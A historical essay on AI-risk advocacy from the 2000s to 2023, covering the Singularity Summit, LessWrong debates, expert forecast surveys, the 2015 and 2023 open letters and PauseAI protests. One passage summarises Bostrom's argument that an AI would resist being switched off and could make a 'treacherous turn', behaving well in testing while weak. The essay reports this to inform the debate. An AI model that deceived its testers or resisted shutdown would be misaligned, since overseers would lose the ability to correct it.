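Ben Goertzel, the head of an AI company called Novamente, took a greater risk by predicting a nearer date. In 2006 he gave a talk titled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". At a conference three years later, The New Atlantis (2009) reported, he said he had just seven years left. The original forecast had assumed that people really tried, which makes it almost impossible to refute. When 2016 passed without a Singularity, he could reply that nobody had made the effort. The condition also undermines his countdown, because if the ten years start only when serious funding does, three years without funding still leave ten. The forecast was partly a request for money, and Futurismic's *The AI Manhattan Project*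 (2007) noted that the head of an AI company probably had a vested interest in claiming that a huge project could succeed within a decade.

### The Summits and Singularity University

Goertzel gave his 2009 talk at the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that the Singularity Institute had founded in 2006 with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. By 2011 it drew about 1,000 people. Past speakers listed in MIRI's *Singularity Summit* include promoters such as Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought talk of a Singularity very premature, and the professional sceptic Michael Shermer. In Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, Shermer recalled that he had to give his talk early because another speaker could not get a small swarm of robots to work, amid much boasting about computers taking over the world.

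The Summit brought the Institute money, press coverage and a few researchers. The philosopher David Chalmers was one of several speakers who went on to write work that the Institute considered important to its mission. The drawback was that Kurzweil was far more famous than his hosts. When Horgan, an experienced science journalist, interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, he assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil, and the conversation went badly. Kurzweil was the best-known person promising that AI would abolish death, while Yudkowsky feared that it might kill everyone. The general public was probably no better than Horgan at telling their views apart.

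Singularity University made the word "singularity" vaguer still. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded it in 2008 on a NASA campus in California, with backing from Google. It offered a nine-week graduate programme and a ten-day course for executives, and Geraci reports that more than 1,200 people applied for the first 40 graduate places. Diamandis told executives that they would learn how technology might change their industries in the next five to ten years, which could be useful to them whether or not the singularity came in 2045, as Kurzweil predicted. They paid up to $25,000, according to Horgan's *Singularity Schtick* in Scientific American. Google later ended its grant of $1.5 million a year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Singularity University*.

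### Salvation by computer

Geraci, a scholar of religion, gave the name *Apocalyptic AI* to the outlook that Kurzweil shared with Hans Moravec and a few other authors. He compared it with ancient Jewish and Christian writings in which God is about to defeat evil and the righteous will live forever in a purified kingdom, with new angelic bodies. In the modern version, as he described it, evolution takes the place of God. People suffer because their bodies learn slowly and then die, but technology will inevitably free them to live on as software in a virtual paradise, where even the dead may return as simulations. Kurzweil did not wholly object to the parallel and had himself called the work a "spiritual quest".

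Geraci was interested in how the forecasts were received. He thought familiar themes of salvation gave the books an authority that their technical content alone would not have had, but he did not argue that these themes made the forecasts false. He had plenty of evidence that the ideas had spread. A film about Kurzweil was one of 24 that the Tribeca festival accepted from more than 2,200 submissions, and a congressional committee's report on nanotechnology discussed the Singularity in 2007. In Geraci's own survey, 30% of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one of the books, though he recruited them partly through a hobbyists' website. He also said that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology, which is harder to accept because the field had many ordinary scientific and commercial supporters.

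None of this shows that the religious themes persuaded readers. A reader may be drawn to the ideas simply because they dislike the thought of dying. Geraci compares the United States with Japan, where he thinks Buddhist and Shinto ideas make robots easier to welcome. His comparison suggests that religion can affect how a society receives a technology, but the two countries differ in many other ways.

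Critics used the resemblance to dismiss the idea. The Kenyon Review (2013) cast Kurzweil as the prophet of a new god that people would build out of themselves. Horgan observed that clever, accomplished people also believe in resurrection and reincarnation, which makes neither more credible. He was right that the believers' fame proves nothing, but his point did not address the growth curves. Bringsjord (2011) and his co-authors made a more damaging charge, that believers in the Singularity were fideists, people who hold a belief on faith without an argument for it. They noted that even in religion, thinkers such as Descartes and Leibniz had regarded fideism as wishful thinking.

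Advocates replied that they were doing philosophy and science, which is how transhumanist groups generally described their work, and Kurzweil could point to his data. The Singularity Institute could add that, unlike the Book of Revelation, it did not regard a happy ending as inevitable. It thought the outcome depended on whether programmers solved certain technical problems first. Still, the Institute also believed in an approaching event that would either destroy humanity or bring it unprecedented well-being. It had not shown when the event would come, and its own supporters were complaining about this.

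### Is it worth persuading millions?

In 2009 Michael Anissimov, who later became the Institute's media director, launched a website of essays on AI safety called *Terminator Salvation: Preventing Skynet*, timed to benefit from a new film. Skynet is the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* series. *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet*, a post on the Institute's online rationality forum, LessWrong, asked whether such a site could work and how to change the opinion of millions of people efficiently. Its author reported that almost every clever person he spoke to about AI found some reason to do nothing. He suspected that most people follow socially accepted opinion instead of analysing an issue. His example was that people unplug phone chargers, which saves a trivial amount of power, because everyone around them approves.

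One commenter used the author's example against him, arguing that if wide concern for the environment had mostly produced useless gestures, wide concern about AI might do the same. It was not obvious what an average person could do besides give money to the Institute, and some responses might be harmful. The author answered that public opinion leads to research and policy, which lead to solutions, and cited Britain's decision to build new nuclear plants. Voters had to understand the problem, he argued, because they chose the politicians who controlled research money. But a government needs a research programme to fund, and in 2009 hardly anyone could describe one for making AI safe, let alone a law that would help.

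Another commenter, who had donated to the Institute, thought the main obstacle was the lack of a credible case that the danger was both probable and near. He said everyone already knew from decades of films that AI might kill us, just as they knew an asteroid might. (The New Republic's *The Prophet* traces the usual picture to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in a 1968 film.) He had read Yudkowsky's main paper on the risk several times and found three reasons to think the danger might be imminent: nuclear chain reactions had once surprised people in a loosely similar way, breakthroughs do not keep to a timetable, and the necessary computing power might already exist. He found these reasonable but thought they showed only that the danger "might" be near. He said outsiders compared believers to a religious cult because believers went from "might" to alarm without showing the steps. He asked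 for a probability, even a rough one such as a 1% chance in the next 20 years, and the reasoning behind it.

Someone objected that even a low probability mattered when the stakes were so high. In a world of seven billion people, a 1% chance of extinction equals 70 million expected deaths. The reply was that delaying AI until somebody could prove it safe might also endanger human survival, by leaving humanity less able to cope with other threats. Weighing these risks meant comparing two small probabilities, and nobody had a defensible estimate of either.

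The most telling evidence in the discussion came from a commenter who had explained the risk to two friends. The first agreed that it was serious but kept volunteering for cancer fundraisers. The second was terrified, decided that he had little chance of making a difference, and said he would rather forget he had heard about it. Two people are too few to generalize from, but their reactions show that a message can change a belief without leading to action. The commenter thought social pressure might help, if people got as much criticism for ignoring AI as for not recycling.

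Another suggestion was to convince the few thousand people who worked on AI instead of the public, on the assumption that they had all heard of the issue. The author replied that almost nobody in his own AI department had heard of it.

### The spokesman problem

In August 2010 a graduate student in pure mathematics argued in a LessWrong post, *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, that the Institute was driving scientists away. He wrote that listeners who find one claim incredible trust the speaker less, and then doubt everything else the speaker supports. He had met many able people who he wished would take existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparable) more seriously. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible, and the student believed that they were now less inclined to think about the subject than before.

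His main example was Yudkowsky's answer about what would happen if a meteorite killed him. Yudkowsky had said Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and had named one person who could recognise a replacement for him. The student thought listeners would take this as a claim to be more important than almost anyone alive. Even if the claim were true, he argued, they could not check it, and people are quick to suspect a bid for status. He concluded that donating to the Institute probably increased the danger it was trying to reduce, and advised donors to withhold money until its staff took more care.

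The student's psychological reasoning is plausible, but he had too little evidence for his conclusion. He saw the mathematicians Yudkowsky put off, but had much less chance to see the people Yudkowsky's boldness attracted. Carl Shulman, an Institute researcher, thought the net effect was positive. The student understood Vassar to believe that anyone deterred by such remarks was too irrational to be useful. This would be a bad rule for an organisation that needed mathematicians, since a person can be very good at mathematics and dislike boasting.

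In February 2014 the author added a correction, saying he had since learned that his picture of the Institute was somewhat unrepresentative. He still considered the concerns legitimate, but less important than he had in 2010. He said that the organisation had changed a great deal and that the criticisms no longer applied to it.

Commenters soon began discussing whether the forum was a cult. One reader, who found its arguments on technological risk convincing, said that a recent quarrel, after which a prominent member left, would make any newcomer suspect that it was. Another defended the forum, saying that critics readily spoke up there. A third said that the community met none of the published checklists for identifying cults. A fourth applied two of them, one by the sociologist Eileen Barker and one by Shirley Harrison, and found that the community probably qualified on both. A fifth applied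 the same two and concluded that it probably did not. Arguing in public about whether a community is a cult is bad publicity for it, whatever the outcome.

### Recruiting through rationality and fiction

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) focused on researchers and likely supporters, and included no petition, political campaign or attempt to reach millions of voters. It called for academic papers that outsiders could read, a better website, videos, and coverage in places such as National Public Radio and the technology site Gizmodo. The Institute would look for researchers at universities and mathematical olympiads, and court humanists, critical thinkers and people interested in effective charity. It also expected to draw supporters from LessWrong, which had over 100,000 visitors a month. If annual fundraising rose by $500,000, the extra money would go to researchers, prizes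 and a summer school for gifted young people. The planned research included estimating how soon AGI might arrive, a figure that the critic had asked for in 2009 and the Institute had yet to work out.

Yudkowsky had come to think that he could not recruit people for AI safety directly. He said in 2011 that he had spent several years failing to get others involved before he went back and taught the basics of clear reasoning. He thought an audience that did not know how badly intuition handles large numbers would always prefer a charity for sick kittens. He said the Institute had grown faster since he began this teaching, though the Summits and Kurzweil's fame were also bringing people in.

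His most unusual teaching material was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction, begun in 2010, whose hero investigates magic by experiment. One supporter called it the best publicity the Institute had ever produced and proposed a computer game as a sequel. Others feared that a game would make the Singularity look like a power fantasy. The novel avoided this by teaching habits of thought and leaving AI for later. Recruiting this way was slow, which suited an organisation that thought it had time. The Institute's December 2012 newsletter thanked Ethan Dickinson, a volunteer who had first become interested in rationality through the story and several years later was transcribing Summit talks.

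### Selling the Summit

In the same newsletter, the executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, announced the end of the recruiting phase. The Institute had spent twelve years mostly on building a movement, he wrote, and its mission was "Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He wrote that the community was now large enough to supply qualified researchers, if the Institute could afford to pay them. The Institute had sold the Summit to Singularity University and would put most of the proceeds into a fund for a Friendly AI team. The work required very few people. In November, four researchers had spent a week on one mathematical problem and estimated that the result was enough for one to three papers.

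Singularity University also acquired the Institute's brand and web address. In the university's press release (Singularity University, 2012), Muehlhauser said that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000, when the Institute adopted it to refer to self-improving AI. On 30 January 2013 the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) explained that it needed a new name after the sale to avoid confusion with the university, and that market research had favoured a general one. Researchers had said that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". According to Timelines Wiki, MIRI put less effort into public outreach from that year and concentrated on mathematics.

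## Persuading scientists and donors while arrival looked decades away, 2012–2022

By 2013 MIRI had sold its conference and turned to mathematics, and it was more interested in reaching scientists and donors than the general public. Scientists had little reason to accept a predicted date from Kurzweil or Yudkowsky, but they might listen to other scientists. Researchers who worried about AI therefore collected expert forecasts from old publications and questionnaires.

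### What the experts forecast

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, that the Singularity Institute had assembled. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. He had to use his own judgement for phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range or a deadline.

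The two authors expected experts to do badly. People tend to develop good judgement when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody predicting the first human-level AI gets that feedback. Experts' predicted dates were often fifty years apart. About a third of the predictions classed as expert (21 of 62) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead. One popular explanation is that a date this far away is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem relevant, but too distant to be proved wrong during their career.

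An error about who counted as an expert undermines Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' dates looked like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the dataset had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", so Kurzweil counted as an expert in some rows and a non-expert in others. They agreed with her. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field, and 54% of those from AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The predictions still clustered in that range after the correction, most strongly among people who had chosen to work on AGI, but Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse.

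A questionnaire can reach experts who have never published a prediction. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people to take a survey in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They avoided terms such as "singularity" because these would have associated the survey with a particular camp. The median respondent gave such a machine a 10% chance of existing by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. On average, respondents gave a 31% chance that its long-run effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad.

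These figures depend heavily on who answered. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from people who had attended AGI conferences that Bostrom's institute hosted in Oxford, and only 29 came from the hundred most-cited authors in AI. The conference-goers gave a median date of 2040 and an average 24% chance of an existential catastrophe, compared with 2050 and 8% for the most-cited authors. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To find out whether other non-respondents were equally sceptical, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them to reply, but only three did.

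The averages for the 90% date leave out the 28 respondents who ticked "never." If the medians do too, only about 42% of all respondents thought such a machine was 90% likely by 2075.

AI Impacts chose its respondents more systematically. For the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the team invited everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 of 1,634 replied. The survey used a stricter definition, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of this within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. When the team instead asked other respondents about automating every occupation, the combined forecast reached 50% only at 122 years. Respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected machines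 to do every task in 30 years, compared with 74 for those who had studied in North America.

The 2016 median was 2057 on the question closest to the one Müller and Bostrom had asked. This surprised the team, because machine learning had advanced quickly in the meantime. The new definition may explain much of the difference. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the team changed it partly because they worried that people had taken the old one to mean a fairly low level of performance.

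The group repeated the survey in 2022 and received 738 replies from about 4,271 researchers, a response rate of 17% according to AI Impacts. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) reported a 50% chance by 2059, two years sooner than the 2061 forecast from the survey six years earlier. The form of the question made a larger difference, of 17 years. Grace found that respondents who gave a year for each probability put the 50% point 29 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 46 years away.

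### The case for a pamphlet

These dates made slow work look sensible. In the earlier example, a five-year training programme was a better choice than a press campaign as long as AI had less than a 30% chance of arriving first. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave AI only a 10% chance of arriving within nine years.

The surveys were also useful for persuasion. Müller and Bostrom concluded that if superintelligence was a few decades away and quite possibly bad, that was reason enough to research its effects "before it is too late". Scientists could easily accept this request. In 2016, 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising AI's risks, and only 12% wanted it to give less.

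In *MIRI strategy*, a LessWrong post from about 2013, a supporter argued that MIRI's top priority should be a pamphlet, article or video for people with no technical background. The supporter reasoned that a good explanation might reach a million people, some of whom would donate, while a mathematical breakthrough would add only one theorem and might even bring dangerous AI closer. The supporter had been won over in about 20 minutes of conversation and had convinced other intelligent people in less than an hour. They suggested writing two versions, showing them to likely readers, revising the better one until it stopped improving, and asking every supporter to forward it.

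Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, replied that a four-page pamphlet the organisation once tried had accomplished nothing. He guessed that a charity digging wells in Africa could win five useful supporters with 1,000 pamphlets, while MIRI would need 100,000. That is one supporter per 20,000 pamphlets, far fewer than the one per 1,000 readers Yudkowsky had estimated in 2000, although many people who receive a pamphlet never read it. Muehlhauser preferred to distribute Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story at leading universities and technology companies. Like Yudkowsky, he thought people who first learned to think better were more likely to do something useful about AI.

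Muehlhauser's figures were guesses, and as the author pointed out, one failed pamphlet does not show that every pamphlet will fail. The proposed tests would have cost little and given MIRI real numbers. But they would have measured how many readers became worried, whereas Muehlhauser was counting people who went on to help. Worried readers could do little for MIRI except donate or become researchers.

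One commenter recalled that the median forecast on LessWrong put the Singularity after 2100. He thought 30 years was a reasonable planning horizon, and long enough to build a movement around rationality. An AGI researcher in the same discussion also opposed the pamphlet, even though he expected AGI within 10 to 20 years at most. He said researchers like him, who might actually build the dangerous machine, were still unconvinced, and he wanted MIRI to give them a technical argument first.

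### Reasons for avoiding the public

Advocates feared ridicule, which films had made more likely. Journalists illustrated so many articles about AI risk with a picture of the Terminator that, according to one worried expert, people on every side of the debate were annoyed. Some commenters on the pamphlet thought overexposure had damaged Kurzweil's reputation, although others pointed out that Google had just made him a director of engineering.

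Polarisation was another worry. One commenter argued that the Obama administration had limited mercury pollution but failed to limit carbon dioxide because only carbon dioxide had become a partisan issue. The comparison is suggestive, but cutting carbon emissions affects far more of the economy, so its cost may explain both the failure and the partisanship. Someone else replied that publicity about the climate had encouraged investment in green energy, and doubted that obscurity would have worked better.

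Advocates most feared hostility from AI researchers, whose cooperation they needed. One commenter argued that a bright MIT student who first heard about the danger from an opponent of all technology might conclude that the whole subject was nonsense. He thought something similar had happened with genetically modified food, where bad arguments about poison had led many scientifically minded people to defend the technology in general. Researchers also had their own reasons for hostility. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist, warned that big claims about AI bring publicity, investment and regulation, and that disappointment then brings an "AI winter", a collapse in funding.

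Publicity also risked starting a race to build superintelligence, since a government or company that believed in the technology's power could act on that belief more easily than a frightened citizen could. Public alarm might give way to a backlash, and one commenter thought that overreaction followed by dismissal would leave the cause worse off than if it had stayed obscure.

These are reasons for caution, but they don't all support silence. Hollywood had already spread bad arguments, and if serious people avoided the subject, the student at MIT would be more likely to hear about it from someone else.

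### *Superintelligence* and the 2015 letter

The most influential work of the period was *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014), a long and difficult book by Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who had run the survey with Müller. Bostrom argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and that a machine pursuing nearly any goal would have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well during testing because it understands that it is too weak to do otherwise. Goertzel disagreed and expected developers to catch a badly designed AI before it became clever enough to deceive them.

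If Goertzel is right, visible failures will probably alarm people before it is too late. If Bostrom is right, there may be no such warning, and advocates would have to persuade people by argument alone.

Famous scientists helped make the case. In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *The Independent*, a British newspaper, that creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history" and might also be the last. Even these eminent advocates introduced the subject through a film, *Transcendence*. Of the four, only Russell worked on AI. Armstrong and Sotala had warned that physicists are generally no more accurate than anyone else about AI, however good they are at physics. Hawking's fame could draw attention to the subject, but it was weak evidence that the danger was real.

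In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people concerned about AI risk, with no journalists present. The institute then published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Thousands of people signed it, including Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought the year before. Musk gave $10 million for research grants.

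Unlike the best-known open letter of 2023, the letter did not ask anyone to stop or slow down. A researcher who expected great benefits from AI could sign it without embarrassment, which is probably why so many did. For the same reason, the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many signatories feared a catastrophe. The letter made safety research respectable and helped fund it, as a field-building strategy required.

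### Preventing false beliefs

As more people began discussing superintelligence, advocates had to decide what to do about false claims. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, treated this as a problem in psychology and politics in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018). His main example was a remark by the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had written that as far as he knew nobody was trying to build AGI, and that the concept was "barely coherent". A 2017 survey had identified 45 AGI projects, including one at Harvard, Pinker's university.

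Baum began his case for preventing misinformation with evidence about memory. In one kind of experiment, people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire, then learned that there had been none. They accepted the correction, but many still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story. The old belief remains in memory alongside the new one and is often easier to recall. Repeating a claim to deny it might even strengthen belief in it, although later researchers have had trouble reproducing this "backfire effect". People also resist corrections that threaten their self-worth or worldview, and the idea that machines may surpass humans can threaten both.

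Baum therefore wanted to reach people before they formed a false belief. Advocates could teach prominent speakers about the subject, as climate scientists had done with television weather forecasters. They could also make errors embarrassing. In a randomised study, US state legislators who received letters warning them about fact-checkers later made fewer false statements. Baum suggested spreading a message such as "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI", but conceded that public criticism can damage relationships and that professional contrarians may enjoy it.

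If a false belief had already spread, he recommended explaining in detail what was wrong and why, preferably to people with time to read the explanation. He also advised affirming what an audience cared about, for instance by acknowledging AI researchers' achievements before raising the possibility of superintelligence. He wanted to keep the issue nonpartisan and was encouraged that early AI bills in Congress had sponsors from both parties. His list of important audiences began with AI developers, followed roughly by their funders and regulators, and ended with the general public.

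Baum showed convincingly that corrections often fail, but he had much less evidence that prevention works, and he admitted that his proposals for prevention were more speculative. In the fire experiments, the experimenter knows the facts, whereas most claims about superintelligence are unsettled. Baum also defined misinformation broadly enough to include claims that only later turn out to be false. Nobody can reliably punish such errors before the question is settled without also punishing some people who will turn out to be right.

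His advice on expert consensus has a related problem. He noted that telling people that scientists agree on climate change makes them more likely to believe in it, and he hoped to build agreement on superintelligence through research and discussion. But he also suggested directing funding and conference places towards researchers who accepted that superintelligence was possible, if they were right. If careers depended on the belief, a survey showing that researchers held it would be weaker evidence that it was true.

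### Did the warnings help to start the laboratories?

The fear of starting a race became an accusation against the advocates themselves. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

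Other evidence also suggests a connection. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010, and Peter Thiel, who co-founded the summit, became one of their first investors. When Google bought DeepMind for about $400 million, DeepMind made it promise to set up an ethics board, according to *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for lay readers. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that somebody other than Google should do it first. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made the email public. Musk had already recommended Bostrom's book when Altman wrote to him. In December 2015, Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI, with $1 billion in pledges.

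It is harder to show that the laboratories would not have existed otherwise. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he formed his expectations about AGI around 2001, after reading Kurzweil, a promoter. Many of the 45 AGI projects in the 2017 survey were in companies and universities that MIRI had not obviously influenced. Neural networks began winning image-recognition contests in 2012, which gave large companies a commercial reason to invest regardless of what philosophers thought. Altman's testimony also calls for some caution, because as head of OpenAI he has an interest in presenting the company's severest critic as one of its founders. Warnings may also have made some developers more careful, as DeepMind's request for an ethics board suggests.

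Nobody can know how the decade would have gone without the warnings. OpenAI's founders might have started a laboratory anyway, or Google might have moved more slowly without a rival. Even if the warnings did lead to a new laboratory, its effect on the date of AGI would depend on how soon somebody else would have made the same discoveries.

Still, the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that talking only to influential people may have carried a greater risk of starting a race than mass publicity would have. Advocates had avoided mass publicity partly because they feared a race. But the known links run through a conference, a few investors and a book for educated readers, all part of the attempt to persuade scientists and donors. That attempt reached people like Thiel and Musk, who could found an AI company, as readers of a mass-market pamphlet usually can't.

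### Unprepared for the public

After 2022, when ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation, some supporters complained that the field was not ready to speak to the public or to politicians. One asked in an online discussion why MIRI had not set up a think tank in Washington years earlier. The supporter argued that the think tank could by then have been using its contacts to press for rules on large training runs or AI chip production. Those rules would not have solved the problem, but the supporter thought they would have gained time.

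Another participant replied that advocates could not communicate a plan they did not have. He argued that delaying a catastrophe by a year or two was still a poor outcome, and cited OpenAI as evidence that an attempt to help could make things worse. The supporter thought that not knowing the perfect solution was a bad reason to do nothing, but conceded that MIRI might have lacked the money and that it had not been obvious before 2022 that politics would offer much leverage.

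The complaint is easier to make in hindsight, since AI researchers surveyed as late as 2022 still estimated a 50% chance of arrival by 2059. But distant dates were not a good reason to train mathematicians and neglect political staff. In 2013 the field believed it had decades, and a new think tank needs years to recruit people and earn legislators' trust.

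## The turn to the general public, 2022–2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months millions of people who had never read about AI had talked to it. Advocates no longer had to ask strangers to imagine a machine that could write an essay or a computer program, because anyone could try one. Some risk advocates who had avoided the general public for a decade began to seek its attention.

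### Nearer dates

Experts' forecasts also moved earlier. Between the surveys that Grace and colleagues ran in 2022 and autumn 2023, the 50% date for machines doing every task moved from 2060 to 2047. (The team first reported the 2022 figure as 2059, then revised it after small changes to its code and data cleaning.) That date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The 50% date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey.

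The new survey drew on six publication venues, up from two in the old one, but the team found that this had no notable effect on opinion. The wording of the question doesn't explain the change either, because even the version that produces later dates gave 34 years, compared with 37 in the combined 2022 forecast.

Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. ChatGPT may have changed researchers' sense of how far AI would go more than their view of any one skill, or a question about "every task" may be so abstract that people answer it partly by mood.

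The near end of the forecast also moved less, with the 10% date going from 2029 to 2027. A straight line between the published points gives about a 12% chance of arrival within five years of the survey. In the earlier example, a press campaign was better than a five-year training programme only if that chance was above 30%. An advocate who accepted the average researcher's dates therefore had little reason to change strategy based on the forecasts alone. Forecasters on Metaculus also brought their dates forward in these months, but advocates had another reason to change strategy, as the public had become easier to interest in AI.

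### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said that the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to it quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would enforce. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated material, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

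Unlike the institute's 2015 letter, which had asked only for research, this one asked companies to give something up. Even so, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May there were 27,565. The letter attracted people with different worries by mentioning propaganda and lost jobs as well as the loss of control over civilisation. Both Daron Acemoglu, an economist who warns against AI hype, and Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, signed it. As in 2015, the signatures show little about what each person feared.

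The Future of Life Institute's staff conceded in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that some signatories had hedged and that pranksters had added false names before the launch. They suggested defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by the amount of computation used in training. They also admitted that the government measures proposed in the letter would take longer than six months, but hoped a pause would help build the political will for them. They cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them.

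Some people who worried about AI thought a pause would make matters worse. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that *alignment*, the work of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, is almost inseparable from making AI more capable. Many promising alignment methods use capable models to supervise or train other models, so research might stall if models stopped improving. The letter left researchers free to study existing systems, which weakens this objection to a six-month pause but not to a long one.

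A second objection was that the first large training run after the pause might produce a sudden jump in ability if training methods had kept improving while the size of runs stayed fixed. One supporter of an indefinite pause accepted that this was a real danger and suggested raising the limit on computing power in small, scheduled steps.

### Yudkowsky in *Time*

TIME published Yudkowsky's response on the day the letter made the news. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its present abilities and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. If the first attempt failed, he argued, nobody would survive to learn from it. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the closure of the biggest computer clusters, and a limit on computing power that would fall as training methods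 became more efficient.

In 2000 Yudkowsky had planned to move his project abroad if the United States banned it, but he now wanted an international ban that nobody could escape by moving. He argued that governments should track every specialised chip sold, be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that had not agreed to the ban, and accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

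Readers on an effective altruism forum disagreed about whether the article would persuade people. One sent it to four friends who did not work on AI. The first could not see why a machine would want to kill everyone, but took the experts' concern seriously and favoured slowing development drastically. The second found the danger intuitive but the article overwrought. Another forum reader expected it to alienate people who might otherwise have helped.

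A harsher critic thought the plan made sense for someone more than 99% sure of disaster, but called it "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the chance below 20%. The disagreement depends at least as much on whether governments could enforce such a ban without a war as on the chance of disaster. If a ban removed a 20% risk of extinction and created a 2% risk of nuclear war, many people would accept the trade. The critic imagined repeated bombing of China, so he must have thought war was much more likely than 2%.

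### A sentence that almost anyone could sign

The Center for AI Safety took the opposite approach on 30 May, with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", as with pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no pause or law. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble saying that people found it hard to voice their concerns about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might help. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the statement, expressed the hope that it would bring the subject further into the *Overton window*, the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming extreme.

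The Center for AI Safety's statement asked for so little that it drew signatories who could not easily have supported a pause. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and so avoided the trouble over false names. In *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, Vincent quotes the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

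The statement made it harder to dismiss fear of extinction as science fiction. But it did not specify what making the risk a priority would involve, so the head of an AI company could sign it and still approve a larger training run.

### Protest and lobbying

PauseAI wanted ordinary people to make their own demands. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023, after putting his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the risk. Its first official action was a protest at Microsoft's offices in Brussels on 23 May, although PauseAI also lists protests outside DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco in the days before.

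For the Brussels protest, PauseAI (2023) asked governments, particularly the European Union, to hold a summit on AI risk and halt development until the world was prepared. The group reasoned that any company or country that stopped alone would lose ground to its competitors. It thought only an international agreement could remove the incentive to continue, and that a summit might start work on one. It chose Microsoft as the target of the protest because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

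The press release asked readers whether they would board an aeroplane if half of its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing. It claimed that half of AI researchers gave superhuman AI at least a 10% chance of ending humanity. That figure was near the top of the range found in the survey of autumn 2023, in which 37.8% to 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad. Unlike aircraft engineers, who have records of earlier flights, AI researchers have no earlier superintelligences on which to base their estimates.

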